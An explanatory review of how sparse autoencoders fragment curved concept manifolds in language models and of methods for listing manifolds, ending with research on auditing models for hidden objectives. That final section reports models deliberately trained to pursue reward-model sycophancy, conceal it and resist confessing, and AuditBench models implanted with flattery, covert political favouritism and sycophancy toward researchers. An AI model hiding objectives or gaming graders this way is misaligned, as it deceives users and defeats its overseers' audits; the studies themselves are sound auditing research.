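Bhalla and colleagues prove a theorem about when capture must occur. The manifold must lie in a flat space of *k* dimensions, and the dictionary must contain *k* features that span exactly that space. The SAE must reconstruct the manifold with a small error, and all features in the dictionary must be nearly perpendicular to each other, with every cosine below 1/(2k − 1). An idealised encoder will then rebuild every point on the manifold from those *k* features alone, with an error of the same order as the SAE's.

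These conditions are strict. For a circle, *k* is 2 and the limit is 1/3, so no two features in the dictionary may be less than about 70 degrees apart. A dictionary that has shattered a circle breaks this rule, since neighbouring features on the circle point in similar directions. The theorem therefore shows what a suitable dictionary can do, but not that training will produce one. The idealised encoder is also less restricted than a real one, because it picks features one at a time, best match first, and may give them negative strengths. This is why two features are enough for a circle here, while the earlier example needed three.

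### Forty-eight known shapes

To find out what training produces, Bhalla and colleagues made artificial activations from known shapes. They took eight kinds of shape, including circles, spheres, helices and Möbius strips, made six versions of each, and placed all 48 at random orientations in 128-dimensional space. Each activation was the sum of four points, each from a different shape, plus a little noise. They rescaled the shapes so that large ones would not dominate training. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 features on two million of these activations, allowing from 3 to 25 active features.

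To test whether the SAE had captured a shape, the researchers picked as many features as the shape's flat space has dimensions, choosing those that explained the most, and measured how much of the shape these features could rebuild. The score was highest with about four active features and fell with fewer or more. When too few were active, the SAE used the same features for unrelated shapes and split each shape across several groups, while too many led to redundant features being active for every point.

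The best setting is less clear. Spanning four of these shapes takes ten or eleven features on average, well above the peak. A different measure, how neatly the features sorted into one group per shape, was best with 8 to 16 active features. Choosing a setting would be even harder in a language model, because a single sparsity setting has to serve every concept, and their flat spaces presumably differ in size.

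### Nine concepts in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues then studied a real model, Llama-3.1-8B, using nine concepts that vary continuously: colour, temperature, age, geographical location, day of the week, year, formality, sentence length and political bias. For most of them, they filled in a template, such as a sentence giving today's temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, and recorded the activation at the last token. Plots of these activations showed smooth and often curved shapes. For five of the nine concepts, they also moved activations along the shape, and the model's output changed smoothly to match, so at least these five shapes affect what the model does.

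They trained SAEs of five designs on 500 million tokens of ordinary text, with dictionaries of 32,768 or 65,536 features. The designs were a penalty on total strength, TopK, and the newer variants JumpReLU, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. They repeated the capture test by adding features one by one for each manifold and measuring how much of it those features could rebuild. Averaged over manifolds and designs, the amount rebuilt kept rising well past the number of features that capture would need, then levelled off. This places the SAEs in the dilution regime on average, though there may be exceptions.

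Most of the SAEs, for example, represented years with some features that were active every ten years, for years ending in a particular digit, and others that carried information about the decade. This is arguably a sensible way to describe a date. On the weekday ring, individual features were selective for individual days. In both cases, the features make sense to someone who already knows that they belong together.

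### What an auditor would see

The auditor's difficulty is clearest in an example from Goodfire, which found a manifold of words arranged by how well they rhyme with "-ore". Perfect rhymes such as "door" lie at one end, near-rhymes such as "car" further along, and poor rhymes such as "wire" at the other end. Goodfire then listed the SAE features that reconstruct this manifold, with the labels that an automated system had given them. There are 23, and none of the labels mentions rhyme or sound. They include:

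- words beginning with "Hor"
- the word "correlation" and related statistical terms
- human evolutionary history, especially hunter-gatherers
- party labels in legal opinions, such as "Petitioner"
- boundaries between XML or HTML tags
- geometry descriptions involving the sides of triangles

Seventeen of the 23 labels involve words or fragments containing the letters "or", a pattern someone might notice if they saw all 23 together. An auditor would not see them together, because their index numbers run from 2,478 to 31,747, with tens of thousands of unrelated entries in between. The 17 labels also describe spelling, mostly at the beginnings of words, whereas the manifold concerns how words end when spoken. The other six hint at neither the spelling nor the sound. Goodfire's example shows that the entries would not lead a reader to the manifold, but it doesn't establish that the model uses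 the manifold when it writes verse.

Sometimes the features have good labels, but the labels don't show how the features are connected. Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?*, a plain-language account of the same research, describes two features from the temperature manifold, one labeled "Cold weather and its effects" and the other about extreme heat. An auditor looking for temperature would find both and lose little by not knowing that they are two ends of one scale. The rhyme case is worse because an auditor looking for rhyme would find nothing.

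T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms*, a study of how openly available models count characters in a line of text, also reports that automatic labels often miss what the features do in the counting. If a manifold of this kind represented something like a model's suspicion that it was being tested, its labels in the dictionary might describe only a collection of phrases and formatting quirks. Nobody has shown that any safety-relevant concept is hidden in this way. Among the nine concepts in the Llama study, political bias comes closest to being hidden like this.

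### Grouping features by when they are active

If the dictionary contains the pieces of a curved concept, an auditor might be able to put them back together. Engels and colleagues found the weekday ring by grouping features whose directions are similar. Bhalla and colleagues argue that this method can fail, because features that capture a manifold together may be perpendicular, and features on opposite sides of a ring point in opposite directions. They instead group features by when they are active.

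Simple co-activation is misleading too. Features for beaches and for ice cream may often be active together just because both appear in texts about summer. To separate direct from indirect connections, the team uses the Ising model, which physicists developed to describe magnets. They reduce each feature to a number sᵢ, which is +1 if the feature is active and −1 if it isn't, and fit the probability of each overall pattern as

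p(s) ∝ exp(Σ hᵢsᵢ + Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ)

where the left-hand sum runs over features and the right-hand sum over pairs of features. The number hᵢ accounts for how often feature *i* is active in general. The number Jᵢⱼ, the coupling, is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other features. Once the model has taken a summer feature into account, the coupling between beaches and ice cream should be close to zero.

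The signs of the couplings also indicate how the dictionary represents a manifold. They are mostly positive under capture, because the whole group is active together, and mostly negative under shattering, because one feature takes over as another stops. Bhalla and colleagues therefore group features that have strong couplings, regardless of sign, and then check whether each group's activity has a low-dimensional shape.

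On the artificial data, the method recovered the 48 shapes well, even at some settings where the SAE had not captured them. For Llama, the team applied it to one dictionary of 32,768 features without specifying which concepts to look for. It recovered temperature, colour and political bias as distinct groups. It also found a structure nobody had been looking for, which tracks the degree of measurement error and imprecision in scientific writing. This is encouraging for auditing, because an auditor might want to find a graded form of uncertainty like this but not think to list it. However, the five concepts the team tested for an effect on the model's output did not include political bias or scientific uncertainty.

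The comparison with other grouping methods used only nine features, three each for colour, weekday and temperature. Grouping features by their Ising couplings separated the three concepts more cleanly than grouping them by similarity of direction, which failed to separate them cleanly. But a simpler measure, the probability that one feature is active given that another is, did about as well as the Ising model, so the main reason to prefer the Ising model is the theory behind it.

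Bhalla and colleagues call grouping features after training "a workaround, not a solution". The SAEs they studied are in the dilution regime, where couplings within a group are a mixture of positive and negative, which makes the groups hard to identify. Many features also respond to more than one thing, which makes this harder still. SAE training rewards reconstruction and sparsity but not keeping a manifold in one piece, and grouping can only work with the pieces that training produces. Goodfire is developing architectures designed to find manifolds from the start, and the next section covers the alternatives.

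### Whether geometry explains the earlier failures

Bhalla and colleagues argue more broadly that many negative results with SAEs come from interpreting a curved manifold one direction at a time. If a manifold can be divided in many equally good ways, different training runs will divide it differently. If a feature covers only a patch of a manifold, it will be hard to label, and steering with it may push the activation off the manifold.

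A comparison of features from SAEs of different designs provides some direct evidence about instability. Agreement was weak when the features were matched by direction, and only slightly better when they were matched by their strengths on random text. It was strong when the comparison used only points from a particular manifold. The SAEs had divided the manifold differently but still represented each point as being in the same place. The geometric account predicts this result, although the study did not compare repeated runs of one design and covered only manifolds that the researchers had chosen in advance.

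Delisle and Tan instead trace much of the instability to the single dominant direction that massive activations create. The two explanations apply to different features. In Llama-3.1-8B, the dominant direction comes almost entirely from the first token of a text, and leaving that token out cuts the direction's share of the variance from 97 to 3 per cent. Bhalla and colleagues took their manifold activations from the last token of each prompt, so massive activations are unlikely to explain why temperature or colour is spread over many features. Weekday rings, in turn, would not explain why the most important features in GPT-2 change from run to run.

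Even when training leaves out the dominant direction, many features have no match in another run. Geometry might explain some of them, but simple circles can't explain many. If two runs each place eight directions evenly around the same circle, every direction in one run is within 22.5 degrees of a direction in the other, however the two sets are rotated. That is a cosine of at least 0.92, well above the usual matching threshold of 0.7. A geometric explanation would therefore have to involve manifolds with more dimensions, or features that mix a manifold with other things. Measuring what share of the unstable features lie on manifolds would settle the question, but neither team has done that.

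Other failures don't require curvature. Absorption, for example, also occurs with straight features. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, groups the known failures of SAEs under five assumptions behind the method. One is that each feature is one-dimensional. The others include sparsity and the assumption that the data determine a single correct dictionary.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg think features are more stable than this implies. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), they propose that models have a fixed set of basic features and that larger SAEs recover more of them, starting with the most common. They trained SAEs on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70 per cent of the directions in dictionaries of 4,096 features had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. A feature for the prefix "a" became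 less accurate as dictionaries grew, because features for longer prefixes such as "ab" and "as" took over some of its cases, but it recovered in the largest dictionaries. When they let the smaller SAEs use as many features at once as the largest, the drop in accuracy disappeared, which suggests that overly strict sparsity had caused the splitting.

That fits the circle example, where the sparsity setting also determined the number of pieces. But their main result doesn't rule out manifolds, because they too counted a cosine of 0.7 as a match. At that threshold, a large dictionary would contain a match for every feature in a small one, even if it divided a circle more finely.

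### Manifolds that use up the dictionary

A curved concept can be hard to recognise, and it might also crowd other concepts out of the dictionary. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) ask what happens if an SAE can always improve its score a little by dividing a common manifold more finely.

The circle shows why an SAE might use more directions than it needs. Three directions can rebuild the circle exactly, but an SAE trained with a penalty on total strength can reduce that penalty by using more. If the SAE rebuilds each point from the two nearest directions, the average total strength is 1.65 with three directions, 1.27 with four, 1.05 with eight and 1.01 with 24. The reductions shrink quickly, but for a common concept they add up over many tokens. Michaud and colleagues trained small SAEs on a circle and found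 that the circle could take up dozens of features before the score stopped improving.

Training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can be modeled as an allocation problem, in which the SAE divides its N features among the concepts in the data to reduce the total loss as much as possible. If every concept is a single direction, one feature captures each concept fully. The SAE then learns the N most common concepts, and doubling the dictionary doubles that number.

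Manifolds change this. Suppose that the *i*-th most common concept occurs with a frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that *n* features on one manifold reduce its loss in proportion to 1/n^β. A large α means that concepts soon become rare as one goes down the list. A small β means that a manifold goes on rewarding extra features for a long time. If β is larger than α, the number of concepts found still grows in step with the dictionary. If β is smaller, then

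concepts found ∝ N^((1+β)/(1+α))

and the share of the dictionary that finds anything new shrinks towards zero. Michaud and colleagues offer rough estimates of both numbers. The frequencies of features in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope dictionaries suggest an α of 0.5 to 0.7, and experiments on spheres of six to eight dimensions gave a β of about 0.05. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.05, the exponent is 0.7, so a dictionary ten times larger would find only five times as many concepts.

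A single manifold can take up most of a dictionary's features. In one simulation, only the most common concept was a manifold, and all the others were single directions. With β far below α, an SAE with 100 million features found only 3 million concepts, because nearly all the rest of its features went to the manifold. This would be especially bad for an auditor, because the missing concepts would be the rare ones, and making the dictionary larger would mostly divide the common concept more finely.

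Michaud and colleagues don't claim that this happens in practice, and their experiments include strong evidence against it. The SAEs kept benefiting from more features on spheres where every point was the same distance from the origin. When that distance could vary, as it would if a concept could be more or less strongly present, the SAEs stopped benefiting after about two features for each dimension of the flat space, one for each direction along each axis. The distance does vary in the real weekday ring. The researchers also checked several Gemma Scope dictionaries for the many nearly parallel features that very fine division would produce, and found few.

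In Llama, Bhalla and colleagues found manifolds spread over more features than a compact set of axes would need, so real SAEs represent manifolds less compactly than the ones in this experiment. But these results don't settle whether SAEs keep using more features per manifold as the dictionary grows.

The best evidence on what happens as a dictionary grows comes from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025), a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line of text. The model represents the number of characters in the line on a curved manifold, and ten features cover counts up to 150. Larger dictionaries divided the manifold in much the same way as smaller ones, rather than simply more finely, apart from some splitting by line width. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the start of the line, where the count is zero, fixes where the divisions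 fall. If they are right, the result may not extend to a ring such as the days of the week, which has no starting point.

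## Listing manifolds instead of features

If SAEs break curved concepts into pieces, an auditor might do better with a list of the curves themselves. Each entry would name a concept, describe the shape its values lie on, and explain what a position on that shape means. To find these shapes, some researchers choose a concept and fit a shape to it, while others train a method to search for shapes without choosing a concept first.

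### Fitting a shape to a chosen concept

The supervised procedure starts from activations recorded on templated prompts, as in the Llama study in the previous section. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2026) developed a way to compare possible shapes for such activations. One of their templates gives three people's birthdays and asks the model to pick one of the people. They label each prompt with the correct person's birthday, expressed as a number y from 0 (1 January) to 1 (31 December).

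Each candidate shape is a rule for how far apart two dates should be. On a straight line, the distance is |yᵢ − yⱼ|. On a circle of radius one, it is the distance straight across from one point to the other:

d(yᵢ, yⱼ) = 2 sin(π · min(|yᵢ − yⱼ|, 1 − |yᵢ − yⱼ|))

The two rules differ most at New Year. The line puts 1 January and 31 December as far apart as two dates can be, while the circle puts them at the same point, with the start of July farthest from both.

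Supervised multidimensional scaling looks for a linear map W that turns each activation x into a point in three dimensions, so that the distances between these points match the rule. It minimises

Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

over all pairs of prompts. Because W can draw on thousands of dimensions, it might fit a false shape to the prompts it was fitted on. Tiblias and colleagues therefore keep some prompts back and compute the stress on those:

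stress = Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖ − d(yᵢ, yⱼ))² / Σ d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²

Of the seven shapes tested, the one with the lowest stress fits best. In all five instruction-tuned models, birthdays fitted a circle best, twentieth-century events a semicircle, and frequencies from "every day" to "every six years" a line with logarithmic spacing. No shape fitted well when the labels were shuffled.

They also added noise to a two-dimensional subspace found this way, which made Llama-3.2-3B worse at the task. The same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect, so the model evidently depends on the subspace they found. The test is weaker evidence about the shape, since noise would disrupt the representations of dates whether they lay on a circle or a line.

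The procedure would suit an auditor who already suspected something measurable. As Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge, it tests candidate shapes and doesn't discover new ones, and it needs labelled data with a meaningful distance between labels. A concept like loyalty to a hidden goal lacks the kind of distance that dates have, and an auditor who doesn't suspect the goal would never write a template for it.

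### Searching without a chosen concept

The usual reply is to search without supervision. Such a search found the weekday ring, but it left a lot of work for the person reading the results. Engels and colleagues sorted the features of a GPT-2 dictionary into 1,000 clusters and ranked the clusters by how hard they were to split into simpler features. Weekdays ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. An auditor working down the list would have gone through 25 other clusters before finding all three, and a slightly different ranking put months 105th.

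Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few interpretable shapes. There may not be many, they may have failed to recognise some, most shapes may have more than two dimensions, or the clustering may be too weak. The list is nearly complete if there are few shapes to find, but under any of the other explanations it could be missing most of its entries.

The manifolds the search did find were good. In Mistral 7B, moving activations around the ring found from clusters changed the model's answers nearly as well as moving them around a ring fitted with labels. Both rings came from layer 8. When the researchers applied them at layer 6, the ring from the clusters still worked, but the labelled one had almost no effect.

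Goodfire has since built a method that learns groups of directions from the start, which Fel, Jacobs and colleagues call a block-sparse featurizer in *Structuring Sparsity* (2026). Their main version works like a TopK SAE but selects blocks of several directions, often three, instead of single features. An active block can use all its directions, with positive or negative strengths, so one block can represent a ring. The size of the block's contribution gives the concept's strength, and the position within the block gives its value. The block has to switch on as a whole. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) points out that if its coordinates could be selected separately, the block would become a set of ordinary features.

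Fel and colleagues trained these featurizers on image models. In DINOv3, one block follows the amount of sunlight on an object and another follows its shadow, whatever the object is. They found these blocks by rendering twelve objects under a moving sun and ranking the blocks by how closely they tracked the light. Although the training was unsupervised, the researchers had to think of lighting before they could recognise the blocks. An auditor with thousands of unlabelled blocks would also have to think of a property before recognising the blocks that track it. There is at least one exception, the manifold of scientific uncertainty that Ising grouping found in Llama although nobody had been looking for it.

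There is also less evidence for language models. Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would suit them poorly if applied directly. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) reports a different unsupervised method, trained at scale on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. It describes activation space as many local regions, each with a centre and a few directions of variation. The method beat other unsupervised methods at locating concepts, but it treats each activation as belonging to a single region. When Fel and colleagues tested it on artificial activations that were sums of several manifolds, it recovered only 38 per cent of each manifold's variance, while blocks recovered 93 to 97 per cent. Adding the regions together raised its score to 88 per cent, though they regard that as a makeshift fix.

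### Fewer entries, but longer ones

The strongest argument for listing manifolds is that the list would be shorter. The rhyme manifold in the previous section would take one entry instead of 23. A similar case is the well-known family of neurons in InceptionV1, an older image model, that each detect curves of one orientation. SAE features fill most of the gaps between those neurons, but each feature covers only a narrow range of angles. Fel and colleagues found a single block that covers all 360 degrees.

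The researchers make the argument more precise by counting the bits needed to describe an activation. Some of those bits specify which units are active. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 blocks of three directions each, and 20 blocks are active. Specifying those blocks takes about 205 bits, while specifying the same 60 directions individually from 30,000 takes about 620. Each active block also needs bits for several coordinates, and larger blocks need more. On DINOv3, the total was lowest with blocks of two to four dimensions, and lower than for single directions at every dictionary size the researchers tried. Blocks that could have used 16 dimensions used about three on average.

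An auditor would therefore have fewer entries to read, but each would take more work. The individual directions in a block have no meaning, because rotating them within the block gives an equally good description. Fel and colleagues choose new axes along which the block varies most, but someone still has to work out what those axes mean, and sometimes they have no obvious meaning. For example, the team mapped several blocks from the image generator SDXL onto grids and generated an image for each grid point. Neighbouring points gave similar hats or cups of coffee, but the grids' axes were not interpretable.

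Even the curve block is more complicated than "orientation, from 0 to 360 degrees". As a curve makes one full turn, the activations go round one loop once, a second loop twice and a third loop three times. An entry that described only the first loop, a simple circle, would account for 59 per cent of the block's variance.

### Entries that are whole functions

Some entries may be longer still. A position on the weekday ring is a single value, but a model may also need to represent a function, which has a value at every point of some space. For example, a belief about where a lost object is assigns a probability to every place it might be. Yocum, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Manifold Geometry Encodes Feature Fields*, call such features feature fields. Their examples include belief distributions and the value functions of decision-making systems, which measure how good each possible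 situation is.

An ordinary linear probe has one vector w, and its product with the activation x gives one number. The linear field probe of Yocum and colleagues has a vector w(s) for every point s in the space, so that the same activation gives a whole function:

f(s) = w(s) · x

They prove that the shape that w(s) traces determines which functions the network can represent linearly. For example, suppose s is an angle for the day of the week and w(s) = (cos s, sin s), which traces a circle. An activation with components (a, b) then represents f(s) = a cos s + b sin s, which always has exactly one peak and one trough, so it can express "probably around Tuesday" but not "either Monday or Thursday, and nothing between". The network needs more dimensions to represent two peaks, such as a second loop (cos 2s, sin 2s).

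*The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) applies the idea to a language model's estimate of the average of a bell curve. The researchers trained separate probes for averages from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, and found that they formed one coherent field. *Belief manifolds and how to steer along them* gives the properties that distinguish a field from a set of unrelated classifiers. The probe directions have to change smoothly with the average, interpolating between them has to give the probes for values in between, and each probe should work only for averages close to its own.

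To read an entry such as "the model's belief about where the user is", an auditor has to look at the whole function, not just a label and a coordinate, because a belief divided between two cities can have the same average position as a confident belief in a town halfway between them. If w(s) spans only a few dimensions, a few numbers determine the whole function, and in the circle example a and b are enough. But somebody has to work out w(s) first, which is feasible for locations or days, while for a belief about a user's intentions it isn't clear what space s would range over.

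### Geometry that the prompt creates

A list compiled in advance can include only structures that exist before the model processes its prompt. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, showed that prompts can create new ones. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "bird" and "sand", at random on a four-by-four grid, and generated a long sequence of words by moving at random between neighbours. They gave Llama-3.1-8B only the sequence. Once the sequence was long enough, the average activations for the words formed a grid in which each word had the same neighbours as in the original. Soon afterwards, the model's accuracy at choosing a valid next word began to rise quickly. In a similar experiment with a ring, the activations for "apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer but on opposite sides in a late one, because the two words were opposite each other on the ring.

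The experiment with weekdays is the hardest case for an inventory. Park and colleagues arranged the seven days on a ring in a scrambled order. The calendar ring remained in the two directions of greatest variation, and the scrambled ring appeared in the next two. With enough context, the model followed the scrambled order. The entry "weekdays, on a ring in calendar order" would still have been correct, but an auditor relying on it would have predicted the wrong answers.

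The geometry also changes with more ordinary prompts. In their birthday experiments, Tiblias and colleagues kept the same three sentences about birthdays and changed only the question. The representations at the end of the prompt formed a circle when the question was about the order of the birthdays, and separate clusters when it was about who was born in summer. *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (2026) extends this kind of study to natural text, few-shot tasks and riddles.

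One reply is that much of this geometry may have little influence on behaviour. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, reproduced the grids in four open-weight models. The models could continue a sequence directly, but their performance dropped sharply when the sequence came in the user's message and they had to answer in a new turn, even though the grid in the activations was just as clear. In a harder task, the prompt gave examples of a rule such as "move two steps down the grid", and the models had to apply it to a new word. They got at most about 40 per cent right on a four-by-four grid. Some got more than 75 per cent when the prompt spelled out the coordinates, so the rule itself was not the main difficulty.

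If models mostly do not use the geometry, leaving it out of the list does little harm. However, stronger models may use such structures more reliably. The largest of these four models has 27 billion parameters, and the leading reasoning models of the time, which write out long chains of reasoning, had some success when Lepori and colleagues tested them.

An auditor might also be able to list the fixed operations that a model applies to a prompt, rather than the structures that result. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found features for such operations in Gemma-2-2B, including copying whatever followed an earlier pattern and applying a rule stated in the prompt. Between 4 and 78 features met their criteria for each task, depending on the SAE. They then removed each feature in many contexts and recorded how the model's output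 scores changed. The effects of removing features tied to facts, such as which country a city is in, often lay within a few directions. The effects for the copying and rule-following features were mostly scattered, presumably because the output depends on what the prompt supplies. An auditor could therefore list an operation such as "copies what followed this pattern earlier" and still not know what the model will say.

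### Where one manifold ends and another begins

Two auditors could count different numbers of manifolds in the same activations. In one of Tiblias and colleagues' tasks, each sentence gives an event's starting date and length. Llama-3.2-3B's activations form a sheet with length along one axis and date along the other. An auditor could list this sheet as one manifold with two coordinates or as two manifolds with one coordinate each.

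The sheet counts as two features under Engels and colleagues' definition of irreducibility if date and length are statistically independent, which depends on the text. It should split if a researcher samples dates and lengths independently, but it might not in ordinary writing, where long courses tend to start in September. Engels and colleagues also note that their definition is purely statistical and that irreducibility is a matter of degree in practice, so the definition doesn't settle which division the model uses.

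Methods that group features involve similar choices. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, grouped the features of a Gemma-2-2B dictionary by how often they were active in the same stretch of text. Using two groups separated code and mathematics from English, and using three also split English into dialogue and long scientific papers. The boundaries moved when they changed the measure of co-occurrence, although a group for code and mathematics appeared with all five measures. These groups are much broader than a weekday ring, but the agreement suggests that some divisions don't depend on the method.

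Jerpelea and Ananthram (2026), in *A Deeper Analysis of Block-Sparse Featurizers*, tested whether blocks find the right divisions in artificial activations built from 128 known shapes, half of them straight lines and half curved. Each block was big enough for any of the shapes. On average, the best-matching block recovered 77 per cent of a shape's variance, while the best way of grouping SAE features after training recovered 65 per cent. When some shapes tended to occur together, the grouping method's recovery fell to 59 per cent, but the blocks' recovery did not change.

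Still, some shapes were split between two blocks, and which shapes were split varied between training runs. This happened even with exactly 128 blocks, one for each shape. In other cases, a single block combined as many as three unrelated straight features. Jerpelea and Ananthram also trained block-sparse featurizers on two real image models, DINOv3 and CLIP, and found that most features were spread over several blocks. An auditor reading those blocks would face a milder version of the problem with SAE features.

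Most blocks had a clear match in other runs, and every shape was recovered whole in at least one of ten runs. A new selection rule, which makes overlapping blocks compete for a feature, raised the share of well-recovered shapes from 77 to 90 per cent. All of these results come from artificial data, where the researchers could check each block against the true shapes.

### How much of the model the list covers

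An auditor with a list of 500 well-described and tested manifolds would have no accepted way to measure what share of the model's behaviour they account for. Supervised studies usually test each manifold on a task chosen for it, such as comparing birthdays. Adding more concepts to the list does not show how many remain.

Unsupervised methods produce a reconstruction of the activation, so researchers can measure how much of the variance the reconstruction explains. But Fel and colleagues found that explained variance rises with more blocks, more active blocks or larger blocks, which makes it useless for choosing between methods. For example, a single block with as many dimensions as activation space would reconstruct every activation perfectly but give an auditor no useful information.

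They looked for a better standard by degrading DINOv3's activations step by step and measuring performance on tasks that use them. Classifying images and marking out objects in them hardly suffered until the explained variance fell to about 80 per cent, but estimating depth needed about 90 per cent to keep 95 per cent of its accuracy. A reconstruction can therefore be good enough for one task and not for another. This approach gives a sensible target when the task is known, but an auditor looking for a hidden objective doesn't know which task matters. Counting bits doesn't solve this either, because it compares the efficiency of two descriptions without showing which behaviours they miss.

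A more direct measure would be to run the model using only the contributions of the listed manifolds and check how much of its behaviour remained. Delisle and Tan did something similar with SAE reconstructions. As with explained variance, though, a good average score could hide rare omissions.

Michael Byun of Goodfire says in *Inside BSF* that the block method probably shouldn't change anyone's opinion of how safe current models are, though it should change their view of how feasible it is to understand and control those models.

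For now, a list of manifolds in a language model is unlikely to be more complete than a feature dictionary. Grouping SAE features can't add anything missing from the dictionary, and templates cover only the concepts that researchers thought to try.

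## Finding a hidden objective

An incomplete list of features or manifolds can help an auditor find a problem in a model, even though it can't show that the model has none. To measure how much it helps, researchers train a model to pursue a hidden objective and give it to investigators who don't know what the objective is. They then compare how often investigators find the objective with and without a particular tool.

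An alignment audit starts with hypotheses about what a model might be pursuing. The auditor drops some and forms others using evidence from the model's behaviour, training data and internals. The auditor then confirms the surviving hypothesis by predicting what the model will do in a new situation. Suppose a chatbot keeps adding chocolate to savoury recipes. This could be because it learned from bad recipes, because its developers accidentally rewarded chocolate, or because it believes graders like chocolate and is trying to please them. But only a chatbot trying to please its graders should start using bullet points everywhere after reading that graders like them.

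### The auditing game

Developers often train a chatbot using a reward model, a separate network that imitates human judgements and scores the chatbot's answers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, even when it recognised that users wouldn't want it. They call this objective reward-model sycophancy.

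The researchers first trained the model on invented articles, memos and chat logs about a fictional Oxford study that had supposedly found 52 biases in reward models. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to answers that recommend seeing a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and held back the other five. To keep the objective hidden, they made one of the 47 a bias against admitting that such flaws affect a model's behaviour, and they also trained the model to resist prompts designed to make it confess.

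After training, the model exploited the five held-back biases much more often than before, although nobody had rewarded it for doing so. When a news article in the prompt described a new reward-model bias, the model also tended to follow that bias while answering a question about a different article. This effect was weaker when the article attributed the same preference to someone else, such as mathematicians. A model that had only learned 47 separate behaviors would not generalize in these ways.

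Marks and colleagues define a model as having an objective if it acts consistently with pursuing that objective across many settings, including unfamiliar ones. This definition doesn't require the model to represent the objective internally, so an audit of internals alone could in principle miss it.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how the researchers had trained it. Three received its weights and training data, including 4.5 million pretraining texts, about 450 of which were the invented documents. The fourth could only send the model messages. The teams had to explain one of the held-back biases, the model's habit of ending poems with a stanza about the poem itself, and list related behaviours. A team succeeded if it traced the habit to the model's knowledge of reward-model biases and named more than 90 per cent of those biases.

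| Team | Access | Route to the invented documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, SAEs | An SAE feature | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, SAEs | SAE features and prefilled answers | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no SAEs | Prefilled answers and keyword search | 10 |
| 4 | Messages only | Never found them | more than 70 |

On Team 1, one researcher gave the model a sentence saying that the assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviours, and looked at which SAE features were active on the final full stop. After checking almost 200 features, the researcher found one whose top passages were the invented documents about reward-model biases.

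Team 3 used prefilling, in which the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and lets the model continue. The team began the answer with a fake private note about what the model should remember not to mention. In later tests of this prompt, 11 per cent of the continuations mentioned reward models or the training method that uses them. The team was about to search the data for such terms when it found them by accident. Carlos Mendoza, a made-up name in one training example, also appeared in an invented document because the language model that wrote the texts kept reusing it.

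The hours are weak evidence about the value of SAEs, because the teams differed in size and background, and the two teams with SAEs finished first and last among the three that succeeded. Marks and colleagues later found an easier method that would have worked as well as Team 1's. They used a small, publicly available model to rank the training texts by similarity to Team 1's sentence, and one of the invented documents came 20th. This search didn't use the audited model, so Team 1's feature may have responded only to text about AI behaviour, without revealing anything hidden in the model.

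SAEs did better than search when the auditor had only examples of the odd behaviour. A recipe with chocolate in it doesn't resemble an article about reward models, so searching with the recipe usually fails, but the model's activations on the recipe can include a feature for reward-model bias. Marks and colleagues also checked which features were active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn in 100 ordinary chats. Of the 83 features active there more than 90 per cent of the time, two concerned reward-model bias. These results are better evidence that SAEs can reveal hidden knowledge, but the researchers already knew the answer when they ran the comparisons.

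They also tested whether such features influence the behaviour, by strengthening or weakening each one and measuring how much this changed the model's probability of writing, say, "chocolate". The reward-model features had large effects, but for some biases the effect was the opposite of what was expected, and the researchers couldn't explain why. An auditor who expected a relevant feature to promote the behaviour might have wrongly rejected it.

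The SAEs' training data included the invented documents, which is another advantage a real auditor might lack. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite a follow-up in which automated auditors succeeded with an SAE trained on those documents and failed with one trained on other text.

### Fifty-six models and an automated auditor

A game with four teams can't rank auditing tools, and the same people can't play it twice. *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), replaced the human teams with an AI agent and used 56 models instead of one. They implanted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and giving researchers from Anthropic only positive feedback.

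Each behaviour appears in four models. Two learned it from transcripts that demonstrate it, and two from documents that describe it. Within each pair, one model received milder training against confessing, and the other received stronger training that also penalised its earlier confessions. Without training against confessing, the models that learned from documents confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts, and the stronger training reduced this to about 2 per cent.

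The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and had one extra tool in most conditions. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses and succeeded if any of them described the implanted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times with each combination of model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools all changed how the agent prompted the model, and none looked inside it:

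- continuing a plain text with no chat formatting (58.0 per cent)
- writing the user's next message instead of the assistant's (53.2 per cent)
- prefilling the answer (51.6 per cent)

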